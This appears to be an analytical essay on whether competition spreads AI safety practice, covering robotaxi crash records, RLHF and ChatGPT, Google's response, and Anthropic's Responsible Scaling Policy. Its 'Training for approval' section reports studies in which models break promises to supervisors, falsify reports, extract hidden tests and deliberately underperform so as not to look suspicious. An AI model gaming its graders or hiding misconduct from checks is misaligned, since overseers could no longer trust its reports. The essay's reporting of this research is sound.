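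Tesla's crash rate remains uncertain. Fortune (2026) counted 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles, or 17.5 per million miles. Electrek put Tesla's rate at about four times that of human drivers, but 17.5 is only slightly higher than Chen and Shladover's figure for Uber drivers in San Francisco, so the comparison depends heavily on which human crashes are counted. Most of Tesla's cars also had monitors who could prevent crashes, so the rate understates how often the software would crash without them.

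Tesla's own claims are no more conclusive. In July 2026 it said its robotaxis had driven 380,000 miles without monitors and without a "notable" incident, according to Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*. At the human rate in Waymo's comparison, average drivers would have a better than even chance of covering that distance without an airbag crash.

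### Pressure to hurry

Waymo's success has also made Tesla look slow. Musk had predicted that Tesla's robotaxis would reach half of the American population by the end of 2025, but a year after the launch they served only parts of a few cities. BNN Bloomberg quotes Barclays analysts who said that investors had expected Tesla to expand faster than Waymo and now saw it as slow. After Tesla's executives discussed the delays in July 2026, its shares fell 9.8%, erasing more than $140 billion in market value. Investors may have had other reasons to sell, but a fall of that size gives a company a strong incentive to speed up.

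Tesla has since expanded. Its cars had driven nearly 2 million miles without supervision by the end of September (UA.News, 2026, *Tesla names Q2 2027 timeline for unsupervised FSD in US*). On 3 September it launched the Cybercab, a two-seater without a steering wheel or pedals, in Austin. The same day, NHTSA began examining how Tesla had certified the car (NHTSA, 2026, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*). The cars had eight crashes in their first two months (Loynds, 2026, *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*), but Tesla opened the service in Dallas on 19 November (Teslarati, 2026, *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas*).

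Waymo is not solely to blame for this. Musk was promising robotaxis long before Waymo had a safety record, and Tesla's share price depends on them. But investors seem to have learned from Waymo mainly that there is a market to win. In the two-lab model, this raises d, the sales that a fast firm gains from a slower one.

### Zoox and the Chinese operators

Amazon's Zoox is closer to Waymo in its methods. It uses lidar, has run a small fleet on the Las Vegas Strip and describes its crashes in detail in its federal reports. It was already working this way before Waymo published its main safety comparisons, so there is little reason to think they influenced it. Zoox also hasn't adopted the most useful part of Waymo's openness, which is publishing driverless mileage. IIHS found that only Waymo does this, which makes it impossible to calculate the other companies' crash rates.

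In China, Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide run driverless taxis that use lidar, as Waymo's do. Baidu began selling rides without a human in the car in Wuhan and Chongqing in 2022, again before Waymo had much of a record. These companies need permission from Chinese authorities, and American reporting rules don't cover their driving in China. Their cars resemble Waymo's more than Tesla's do, but the companies seem to have reached similar designs at about the same time.

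### The part that law played

Much of Waymo's safety record would not be public without regulation. California has required companies to report test crashes since 2014, and NHTSA has required similar reports nationally since 2021. To calculate a crash rate, researchers need both the crash counts from these reports and the mileage that Waymo discloses voluntarily.

State permit rules had a more direct effect on Tesla than Waymo's example did. Clubic's *Tesla repousse la conduite autonome non supervisée à 2027* (2026) reports that Tesla keeps a safety driver in every car in the Bay Area because it doesn't want to give its data to the DMV. In Texas, where the rules are looser, it carries passengers with nobody at the wheel. Tesla competes with Waymo in both places, so competition alone can't explain the difference.

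Regulators can also respond to particular failures. Rules that California adopted in April 2026 let the DMV restrict one kind of driving without shutting down a whole service. The DMV used this power against Waymo seven months later.

Liability adds to the pressure. Waymo owns and operates its cars, so crashes cost it money directly, whereas in Tsoy's model the AI provider's customers bear the cost of accidents. In June 2025 a badly injured cyclist sued Waymo after a passenger opened a door into her path, as Baron reports in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*.

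Market forces had some influence on Waymo itself. It published its mileage although no law required it to, and it stopped driving on freeways in Arizona and Florida although California's order didn't require that. A company that sells rides on its reputation for safety has a reason to do both. Waymo's rivals have been able to compete without doing the same.

### Track records for AI models

A frontier lab could build a similar record for the ordinary failures of its models. Chatbots give false answers and bad advice often enough for outsiders to count, and labs could publish how much people use each model, as Waymo publishes its miles. Such a record might win customers, but it would go out of date quickly because each new model can do things the last one couldn't. Waymo faces a mild form of this problem, since it pools crashes from many versions of its software to have enough data.

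The comparison with robotaxis fails for catastrophes. Crashes happen every day in a city, so a robotaxi company can show within a few years that it causes fewer of them. If a lab's models had a 1% chance each year of causing a disaster that killed millions, the lab would still have about a 90% chance of getting through ten years without one. Its record would then look the same as that of a lab whose models carried no such risk.

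Robotaxi failures are also local. Cruise's car seriously injured one woman in one city, and the state could take Cruise's other cars off the road before they hurt anyone else in the same way. If a model could help cause a pandemic, the first clear evidence of carelessness might be the pandemic itself. This is one reason some researchers would rather prove that a system is safe before anyone uses it.

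## Training on human feedback and the success of ChatGPT

Waymo's example has changed its rivals' methods very little, but frontier labs have all adopted reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a technique from alignment research that no law required. RLHF trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Researchers developed it to get AI systems to do what people want, and it also made language models far more useful. OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT, whose success convinced other companies that they had to move faster.

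### How RLHF works

Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding it when it does well. In a game, the score can serve as the reward, but it is hard to write a formula for a graceful backflip or a good answer. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) asked people to compare results instead. The six researchers, including Dario Amodei, worked at OpenAI and DeepMind.

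Their method has three parts, which run side by side:

1. The system tries out different behaviour, and people compare pairs of its attempts. In the 2017 experiments they watched video clips one or two seconds long.
2. A second network, called the reward model, learns to predict people's choices by giving every attempt a score.
3. The system trains to earn high scores from the reward model, which can judge far more attempts than people could.

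If the reward model gives attempt A a score of a and attempt B a score of b, it predicts that a person will prefer A with probability

e^a / (e^a + e^b)

Equal scores give 50%, and scores of 2 and 1 give about 73%. When people's choices differ from the predictions, training adjusts the scores.

Christiano and colleagues used about an hour of human feedback to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. They also found that people had to keep supplying new comparisons during training, or the system could exploit flaws in the reward model.

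### InstructGPT

GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, continued whatever text it received, so a user who asked it a question might get more questions back. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used RLHF to train GPT-3 to follow instructions, and they called the resulting model InstructGPT.

The researchers hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts for GPT-3 to imitate. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a reward model on these rankings. Finally, the researchers trained the model further on 31,000 prompts, using the reward model to score its answers.

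The contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to answers from the full GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. GPT-3 did better when its prompt included worked examples, but they still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time. Contractors who had supplied none of the training data had similar preferences.

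Training the largest InstructGPT model took only about 1.6% as much computation as training GPT-3 had. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, aligning a model was a better investment than training a larger one.

At first, RLHF made the model worse at some standard tests of reading comprehension, common sense and French-to-English translation, a loss known as an alignment tax. Ouyang and colleagues reduced the tax by mixing some of GPT-3's original training, predicting ordinary text, into the reinforcement learning. The model then beat GPT-3 on the common-sense test but remained somewhat worse at translation and reading comprehension. The contractors liked its answers as much as before. The researchers wanted to reduce the tax because they expected few developers to adopt a technique with a high one.

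A month later Anthropic published *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). It reports that RLHF imposed a severe alignment tax on small models but improved the performance of models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters on many tests. At least for this technique, the tax fell as models grew and became negative.

The effects on safety were more mixed, as Ouyang and colleagues' results show.

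| Measure | InstructGPT compared with GPT-3 |
|---|---|
| Making things up when working from a given text | 21% of answers instead of 41% |
| Truthful and informative answers to trick questions | About twice as many |
| Toxic answers when the prompt asks for respect | About 25% fewer |
| Toxic answers when the prompt asks for nothing in particular | About the same |
| Toxic answers when the prompt asks for toxicity | Much more toxic |
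| Social bias on two standard tests | No significant improvement |

InstructGPT followed its users' wishes better, so it produced more abusive text when a user wanted it. RLHF protects people other than the user only if the lab tells its raters to rate harmful answers lower. Anthropic collected ratings of harmfulness and found that training a model to be harmless was in tension with training it to be helpful, although larger reward models handled both better.

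### How RLHF spread

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. OpenAI (2022) said it used the same method as for InstructGPT, but added conversations in which its trainers wrote both sides. ChatGPT gained more than a million users in five days.

Anthropic was already using RLHF when ChatGPT was released. So was DeepMind, which had recently introduced a chatbot called Sparrow, as The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now* notes. ChatGPT's success therefore can't explain why these labs adopted the method. They could draw on the published papers and, in some cases, on the people who wrote them. Amodei left OpenAI to co-found Anthropic, and Leike has worked at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in turn.

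ChatGPT probably helped RLHF spread to the rest of the industry. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, presents RLHF as a standard stage in making an assistant. It also describes how the preceding stage, training on example answers, has grown from InstructGPT's 13,000 examples to millions, many of them written by AI.

It isn't clear how much of ChatGPT's popularity was due to RLHF. Two days before the launch, OpenAI had released another model trained with RLHF, text-davinci-003, for developers. VentureBeat reported that it handled complex instructions better than its predecessor, which had only learned to imitate good answers, but it caused much less excitement than ChatGPT. ChatGPT was free and anyone could talk to it, which may have mattered as much as the training.

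Still, labs had good commercial reasons to adopt RLHF. It made their models better products, OpenAI and Anthropic had published detailed instructions, and a company that already had a language model needed only some contractors and a little extra computing power. AE Studio's *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI* argues that the major labs use RLHF because competition requires it, "not because they necessarily care deeply about alignment".

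In the two-lab model, this means that t was negative. A lab would adopt RLHF even if no customer paid extra for safety, as long as customers wanted a better assistant. RLHF is thus good evidence that some alignment work improves the product and that rivals will copy it when it does, but much weaker evidence for a safety premium.

### Whether competition favours alignment

Rinehart (2026) argues more broadly in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* that the pressure to release new models has also given labs powerful incentives to build better alignment tools.

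The main evidence comes from Petri, an AI system that audits other AI systems. It holds realistic conversations with a model to try to provoke deception, sabotage, flattery and other bad behaviour. A second model then scores the results. Scores for misaligned behaviour fell sharply during 2025 at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, even as their models became more capable. Rinehart quotes Leike, who now leads alignment work at Anthropic, as saying that the field finally has "an alignment metric to hill-climb on", meaning a number that labs can steadily improve.

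In one respect, this is better evidence than the spread of RLHF. Customers seldom see a model attempt sabotage, so a desire to please them can't easily explain why labs would reduce it. But the scores don't show that competition caused the improvement. Labs also employ people who care about alignment, and the companies may want to avoid regulation or a scandal. Rinehart calls xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, "a different story altogether". It competes for many of the same customers, so competition alone doesn't seem to be enough to make a lab improve.

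A sceptic can reply that labs mostly copy the safety improvements that users notice. Users can tell when a chatbot insults them, ignores their instructions or invents a court case, but not whether it would help a stranger build a weapon or behave differently if nobody were checking. They may even dislike safeguards against these dangers.

Meta released a chatbot called BlenderBot three months before ChatGPT. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT* (2023) quotes Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying the public found it boring "because it was made safe". For example, BlenderBot changed the subject when users mentioned religion, whereas ChatGPT would discuss the Quran. LeCun had an obvious interest in blaming caution rather than the product, and BlenderBot still made racist comments. But if rivals believed his account, they would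 have concluded that safeguards drove users away.

### Training for approval

A more basic limitation of RLHF is that it rewards answers people approve of, which are often but not always good answers. OpenAI acknowledged at ChatGPT's launch that the model was too wordy, partly because its trainers preferred long answers that looked thorough. It also noted that this stage of training had no "source of truth", so a convincing wrong answer could earn a high score.

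A model might go further and learn to predict what any grader, human or automated, will reward. This is hard to detect because a model that aims to please its grader behaves the same as one that aims to do what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards the right things.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, found a way to tell them apart in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. The researchers changed what models believed about their graders. They trained two copies of a model, each on a large collection of invented articles, memos and papers. One copy learned that its grader rewarded finishing tasks by any means, while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. The other learned the reverse.

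Højmark and colleagues tested an early and a late version of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, from a training run that involved reinforcement learning but no safety training. Each version had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, which it needed to finish its coding task.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
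|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended much more than the early version's on what it thought would earn a reward. When it believed that its grader wanted honesty, it was more honest than the early version, so an inspector who saw only those results would wrongly conclude that training had made the model more trustworthy. A second test, in which models could falsify reports to regulators, gave a similar result.

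Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless preferences, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Across 14 kinds of coding task and four versions of o3, the models increasingly followed the grader's preferences over those of users and OpenAI's leaders. When the invented documents instead gave users and leaders conflicting preferences, the models' choices changed much less during training, so the models weren't just becoming more suggestible. The trend was weaker on some tasks, and the researchers don't know why.

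The effect was stronger in a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on tests. For one preference about coding style, this version shifted towards the grader's choice by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary model. With another model, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 points to 15.

These experiments don't directly test RLHF. Automatic graders scored o3's work during training, and OpenAI's customers never used these versions of the model. But a reward model is also a grader, and it creates the same incentive to produce whatever it scores highly.

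Models that customers do use show related behaviour. Højmark and colleagues cite an evaluation by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried to extract information about hidden tests. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested in the same way. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos, which describes a model that obtained the answers to a task without permission and then deliberately submitted an imperfect solution, reasoning that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

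This complicates Rinehart's argument, because labs that compete to improve their audit scores may end up with models that are better at recognising and satisfying an auditor. Højmark and colleagues warn that a reward-seeking model could do very well on alignment tests and still behave badly when nobody is grading it. The lower scores of 2025 may well reflect real progress, but we can't tell how much from the scores alone.

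### Google's code red

Researchers had been publishing work on RLHF for about five years before ChatGPT was released. ChatGPT had a much larger effect than that work because it showed how many people wanted the technology.

Google had a comparable chatbot, LaMDA, but had limited access to a small group of people, partly because a chatbot that answers questions directly gives people less reason to click on advertisements, which brought in more than 80% of Google's revenue. Mistakes would also have been embarrassing. An analyst told Fortune (2023) that a wrong answer is "not great for a search engine". Microsoft had withdrawn its chatbot Tay within a day in 2016 after users provoked it into racist remarks, and Meta had withdrawn Galactica, a science model, after three days in November 2022.

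In December 2022 Grant and Metz reported in The New York Times that Google's management had declared a "code red". The company reassigned staff, including people from Trust and Safety, the department that deals with harmful content, to develop new AI products. A senior review council met less than two weeks after ChatGPT's launch to discuss the company's plans.

According to an internal presentation described in a New York Times article that Khaleej Times reprinted, Google planned to unveil more than 20 products in 2023. It created a "Green Lane" to speed up reviews by the employees who checked that its technology was fair and ethical, and it intended to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept. Accuracy and safety remained priorities for its search chatbot. For other products, Google would try to reduce hateful and toxic output but not necessarily prevent it.

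An analysis in the same presentation showed that Google's tools were worse than OpenAI's at identifying hateful, sexual and violent content. OpenAI was therefore ahead in one kind of safety as well as in popularity. Google chose to release its products sooner rather than delay them until its filters caught up.

Bloomberg's sources described an even more ambitious goal, according to The Decoder: within months, Google would put generative AI into every major service with more than a billion users. The US Justice Department later argued in its antitrust case against Google that the company had hesitated until Microsoft began adding ChatGPT's technology to its search engine, Bing (Fortune, 2023). The department wanted to show that Google moves quickly only when it faces competition, so it had reason to make the contrast as sharp as possible, but its account agrees with what Google's employees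 told reporters.

Meta reacted similarly. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that its employees circulated memos urging the company to approve AI products faster. Timnit Gebru, who had helped lead Google's ethical AI team until the company fired her, suggested that Google had been slow because it saw too little profit in risking its reputation, a calculation that ChatGPT changed.

ChatGPT made companies raise their estimates of the sales that a fast lab takes from a slower one, which is d in the two-lab model. The reports establish that Google shortened its safety reviews and planned to accept more risk, but not how much harm resulted.

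### Faster imitation and more secrecy

Investors drew the same conclusion as Google. Microsoft put billions of dollars into OpenAI soon after ChatGPT's launch. Fortune (2025) reported that by December 2025 OpenAI expected nearly $10 billion in revenue from ChatGPT that year and hoped to raise another $100 billion.

The pressure had also reversed, and Google's Gemini 3 was now gaining on ChatGPT. In response, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" of his own. In his memo, he promised a new reasoning model within a week and said it had beaten Gemini 3 in OpenAI's internal tests.

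Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, spread quickly. OpenAI released the first widely known one, o1, in September 2024, but hid its full reasoning and didn't publish the training method. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1. DeepSeek may already have been working on the idea, but knowing that the approach worked probably helped. Labs evidently copy capabilities much faster than carmakers copied safety features. American carmakers took about 15 years to adopt a tested seat belt design that Volvo gave away.

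Competition has also made labs more secretive, which matters because RLHF spread through published papers. In February 2023 Jeff Dean, Google's longtime head of AI, told staff to stop sharing their work freely, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Shared AI Knowledge With the World*. Google would now publish research only after it had a chance to use the findings in its products, according to Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up*. By 2025 DeepMind was holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes a researcher there who could not imagine the company publishing the transformer, the design behind modern language models, today.

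A lab that discovered something like RLHF today might well see it as a competitive advantage worth keeping secret. This is a problem for the demonstration effect, because rivals would most want to copy the safety methods that improve the product, and a lab has the most reason to keep those secret. It has less reason to withhold a method that only makes models safer, but its rivals then have less reason to use it.

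### Showing safety without speeding up the race

To prove that safety is profitable, a lab has to show both that its system is safe and that people will pay for it. Once it shows that people will pay, every competitor and investor learns that there is money to be made, whether or not they care about safety. Amodei's admission that a leading lab speeds up the whole field applies to any lab that shows a frontier system can be profitable, however careful that lab is.

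OpenAI can point to some benefits of releasing ChatGPT. In its launch post, it argued that releasing earlier models had taught it how to make later ones safer, and public use exposes problems that a lab might miss. Because language models were improving anyway, ChatGPT may only have sped up the public's discovery of how useful they were, though even a short delay would have given safety researchers more time. Google's response suggests that how the public discovered this mattered too.

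A lab can avoid some of this effect by publishing a safety method without launching a product. The InstructGPT paper did not cause a code red at Google, although it described most of what made ChatGPT a good assistant. But papers mainly influence people who are already looking for such methods. The labs that adopted RLHF early had alignment researchers on staff, and a company without any might ignore a paper until a competitor's product made it important.

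The speed-up also depends on how much people learn from a product. In 2022 few people outside the labs knew what language models could do, so ChatGPT was big news. Investors would now learn very little from another good chatbot, but a system with a striking new ability could still set off a rush to copy it. A careful lab would therefore do least harm by selling a safer version of something its rivals already offer. It would be harder to sell without new abilities to attract customers, but any customers it won would be better evidence that people will pay for safety.

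## Anthropic's scaling policy and the labs that followed it

A lab can also set an example by publishing a safety policy, which rivals can copy without learning how to build a stronger model. Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and cites it as a case of rivals following its lead. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, reports that 11 other companies had adopted similar frameworks by early 2026. But in February 2026 Anthropic dropped the policy's best-known promise, to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models.

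### What the first version promised

The policy dealt with catastrophes, which Anthropic (2023) defined as devastation on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, caused directly by an AI model. Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs:

- ASL-1 models pose no real risk of catastrophe. One example is a system that only plays chess.
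- ASL-2 models show early signs of dangerous abilities, such as giving information about bioweapons that is too unreliable to be useful. Anthropic put Claude 2 at this level and thought its rivals' models probably belonged there too.
- ASL-3 models substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or show early signs of being able to copy themselves and survive without human help.
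- Anthropic left ASL-4 and above for later, and promised to write the ASL-4 safeguards before it reached ASL-3.

Each level came with two sets of safeguards, one for holding a model and one for releasing it. Before training an ASL-3 model, Anthropic had to make sure the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) would be hard for criminals to steal. Before releasing the model, it had to let expert testers try to misuse it, and it could not release the model if they found a meaningful risk of catastrophe.

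Anthropic said it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its models advanced faster than its safeguards. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, it called this perhaps the most notable aspect of its policy. It also would not judge a model less dangerous because people could already do the same things with other companies' language models. The one exception was an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor racing toward imminent global catastrophe.

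Anthropic (2023) hoped that other frontier labs would adopt the same rules, creating a race to the top. A lab that follows such rules can train a stronger model only after it has solved the safety problems of the next level, so wanting to move fast gives it a reason to do safety research. In the two-lab model, d, the reward for speed, would then encourage safety instead of discouraging it, but only if each lab really would stop when its safeguards weren't ready.

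### Who followed, and when

The table gives the date of each company's first framework.

| Company | First framework | Months after Anthropic's |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | December 2023 | 3 |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | 8 |
| Naver and Magic | Mid-2024 | About 10 |
| Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere and G42 | February 2025 | 17 |
| xAI | February 2025 (draft), August 2025 (final) | 17 and 23 |
| Nvidia | 2025 | At least 16 |

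Anthropic (2026) says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks "within a few months". This is accurate for OpenAI but understates how long Google DeepMind took.

No Chinese developer is among these companies. DeepSeek and Alibaba, which release the weights of strong models, had no comparable framework when Williams and Freund made their count, and neither did the French company Mistral. These gaps matter because a developer cannot recall weights once people have downloaded them, and anyone with the weights can train the safeguards away. Meta and Nvidia have published frameworks and also release open weights, but most of the safeguards in these frameworks depend on the developer keeping control of the model.

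### What the copies contain

Other labs adopted the policy's basic structure. OpenAI's first framework rated models from "low" to "critical" on four kinds of danger, including cyberattacks and help with biological and other weapons. Google DeepMind listed "critical capability levels" and matched them with measures for security and release.

These early frameworks also had stopping rules. OpenAI would release a model only if its risk was "medium" or lower after safeguards, and would develop it further only if the risk was "high" or lower. Google DeepMind said it would pause work or take other steps if a model got ahead of its safeguards. Meta's framework ruled out releasing a model with "high" risk and called for stopping development at "critical". The promise to stop had spread too, at least on paper, though each company decided for itself when it had reached its threshold.

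Specific safeguards spread less evenly. Anthropic reports that some companies now use classifiers similar to its own, which are programs that screen conversations for help with bioweapons. xAI instead tied its releases partly to benchmark scores. One of its conditions set a low standard, requiring only that a model lie less than half the time on a test of honesty under pressure.

Outside review has spread least. OpenAI's first framework provided for independent audits but let OpenAI choose when they took place. Williams and Freund found in 2026 that no frontier company except Anthropic explained in a structured way why it decided to go ahead with its models.

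The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, graded seven companies on safety in July 2025. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI with a C and Google DeepMind with a C−. Meta and xAI got a D, and the Chinese companies Zhipu and DeepSeek failed. The five companies with safety frameworks did better than the two without, but having a framework itself earned marks. The range from C+ to D among those five is more informative, because it suggests that adopting a framework does little to guarantee good safety practices.

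### Imitation, agreement and law

OpenAI's framework is the best candidate for a pure demonstration effect, since it came only three months after Anthropic's and no law required it. But the two companies may have been responding to the same influences. Anthropic credits the idea of a scaling policy to Paul Christiano and METR (then called ARC Evals), who were developing it for AI companies in general. The British government was also urging labs to adopt "responsible capability scaling" in autumn 2023, and many of Anthropic's ASL-2 measures overlapped with promises that several labs had made to the White House that July.

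The later frameworks owe more to an agreement made at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, when 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. Google DeepMind published its framework four days before the Seoul announcement. Six of the 11 companies that followed Anthropic published theirs, or a draft, in the month of the Paris summit.

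The Seoul commitments were coordination in the sense used here, because the companies made them together. The coordination was weak, because breaking a commitment carried no penalty. Zhipu, for instance, signed but isn't among the 12 companies with frameworks. xAI had only a draft by the deadline and didn't finish it until August 2025, the month the EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect.

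Anthropic's example remains relevant despite the Seoul agreement. The companies at Seoul promised something very similar to what Anthropic had already published, and they could see that a leading lab had operated under such a policy for eight months without falling behind. Most likely, Anthropic and METR supplied a design, one or two labs copied it, and most of the others adopted it through the agreement.

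Lawmakers then wrote the design into law. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the EU AI Act also draw on company frameworks. Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea and now works on the policy at Anthropic, has observed that lawmakers are much more willing to require something AI companies already do than something none of them does. Regulators were likewise more willing to require seat belts because Volvo already fitted them.

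But SB 53 mainly requires a company to write a document and lets it choose the safeguards, unlike the American seat belt rule, which specified the safeguard. A company that must obey its own framework also has a reason to promise less. Anthropic now has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz relays a complaint by Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode that Anthropic was the first company to create a weaker alternative of this kind, and that the framework contains nothing binding about models used inside the company. Amodei answered Calvin's wider criticisms with a list of sacrifices Anthropic had made for safety, including its support for SB 53.

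### Safeguards that depend on rivals

As frameworks spread, several labs added clauses that let them relax their safeguards if other labs were careless. Anthropic widened its own exception in October 2024. As Williams and Freund read the second version of its policy, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the risk and press the US government to act.

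Google DeepMind said in its February 2025 revision that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. In April 2025 OpenAI added that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, check that it didn't meaningfully add to the overall risk, and keep its protections stronger than the rival's.

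One reasonable argument for such clauses is that a careful lab loses customers and protects hardly anybody by withholding a dangerous ability that a careless lab already offers to everyone. But the clauses also let one lab's bad example spread. If xAI, say, released a dangerous model without safeguards, OpenAI could relax its own safeguards, and Google DeepMind could then cite two rivals instead of one to justify doing the same. OpenAI's conditions would slow this process, but OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met them.

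### What Anthropic dropped in version 3

Anthropic had already weakened its promise before 2026. In May 2025, the month it first activated its ASL-3 safeguards, it changed a footnote so that its security standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing a model. Nine months later, it still described the levels above ASL-3 as "largely undefined", although it had promised in 2023 to write the ASL-4 measures before reaching ASL-3.

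Under another threshold, Anthropic had to produce an "affirmative case" if a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. The case had to explain how Anthropic had reduced the risk that the model would pursue goals of its own. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but said that confidently ruling it out was becoming harder. It published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway. Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy with one that did not include the threshold.

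Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described itself as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risks acceptable. The third version (2026) does not include this commitment. The table compares the two.

| | Before version 3 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards aren't ready | Pause training or delay release | Publish the risks and explain the decision; delay only in certain competitive situations |
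| Security against state hackers | Expected at higher levels | Recommended for the whole industry |
| AI that speeds up AI research | Two thresholds, with an affirmative case due at the first | One threshold, equivalent to the old second one |
| Future safety work | Required safeguards for each level | Public goals that are not "hard commitments" |

Anthropic kept its ASL-3 protections and promised to maintain them whatever its rivals did. It now separates plans like this one from its recommendations for the industry, which it says it cannot follow alone.

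Two new documents are meant to make up for the lost promise. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals for security, alignment and safeguards, and Anthropic publicly grades its own progress toward them. A Risk Report, due every three to six months, covers the dangers of all Anthropic's released models and of internal models that pose significant extra risk. Anthropic must use the report to explain why the benefits justify going ahead and to admit when a model poses a serious risk, even if rivals' models are just as risky.

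Outside experts must review a Risk Report only if it covers a model that could double the pace of AI progress and Anthropic has cut so much from the public version that readers can't judge the conclusions. Anthropic explained that no well-established organisations existed to do such reviews. In April 2026 it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, the power to request a review at other times.

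### When Anthropic would still delay

An appendix to version 3 sets out what Anthropic will do in three competitive situations:

1. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead in building a highly capable model, it will delay as needed until it has a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained.
2. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will match or exceed their safety, and delay until it can.
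3. If a competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

The third promise commits Anthropic in writing to the race to the top, and Williams and Freund encourage other companies to copy it. It also has one of the limits of a demonstration effect, because it covers only safeguards that don't cost Anthropic much more than they cost the rival.

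Neither promise to delay covers a close race in which at least one rival is careless. Anthropic says this is the situation it fears, and it is also where pausing would put the company at the greatest disadvantage.

Version 3 also changed the policy's starting point. Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards and could weaken them if competitors didn't match them. It now starts with weaker ones and will strengthen them if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. If two labs start with equally strong or equally weak safeguards and each matches the other, neither has a reason to change. The first lab's starting point could therefore decide the outcome.

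A lab also cannot easily find out how safe its rivals' unreleased models are. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in. It may never get "strong evidence" about every competitor.

### The reasons for the change

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" if the company stopped training, according to Futurism. He saw little sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* notes that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation. The policy change came during a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of Claude, though Anthropic did not give that as a reason.

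Anthropic argues that the danger depends on what all developers do. If it paused while others continued, it says, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It had also hoped that governments and other labs would be alarmed enough to act together once a model reached a threshold, but it turned out to be hard to tell whether a model had reached one. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't show that the risk is low. Slower studies, including a large laboratory trial, haven't shown that the risk is high, and stronger models arrive before such studies finish.

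Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defends it more strongly than the company does. He says scaling policies were meant to push companies to work harder on safeguards and to try out practices that regulators could later require, and that a voluntary pause was never a main aim. He thinks the old policy had begun to do harm, because declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have been extremely damaging to Anthropic, which put its staff under great pressure to find that no model had. The policy also seemed to require protection against the best state hackers within about two years, which he thought impossible without something like a pause.

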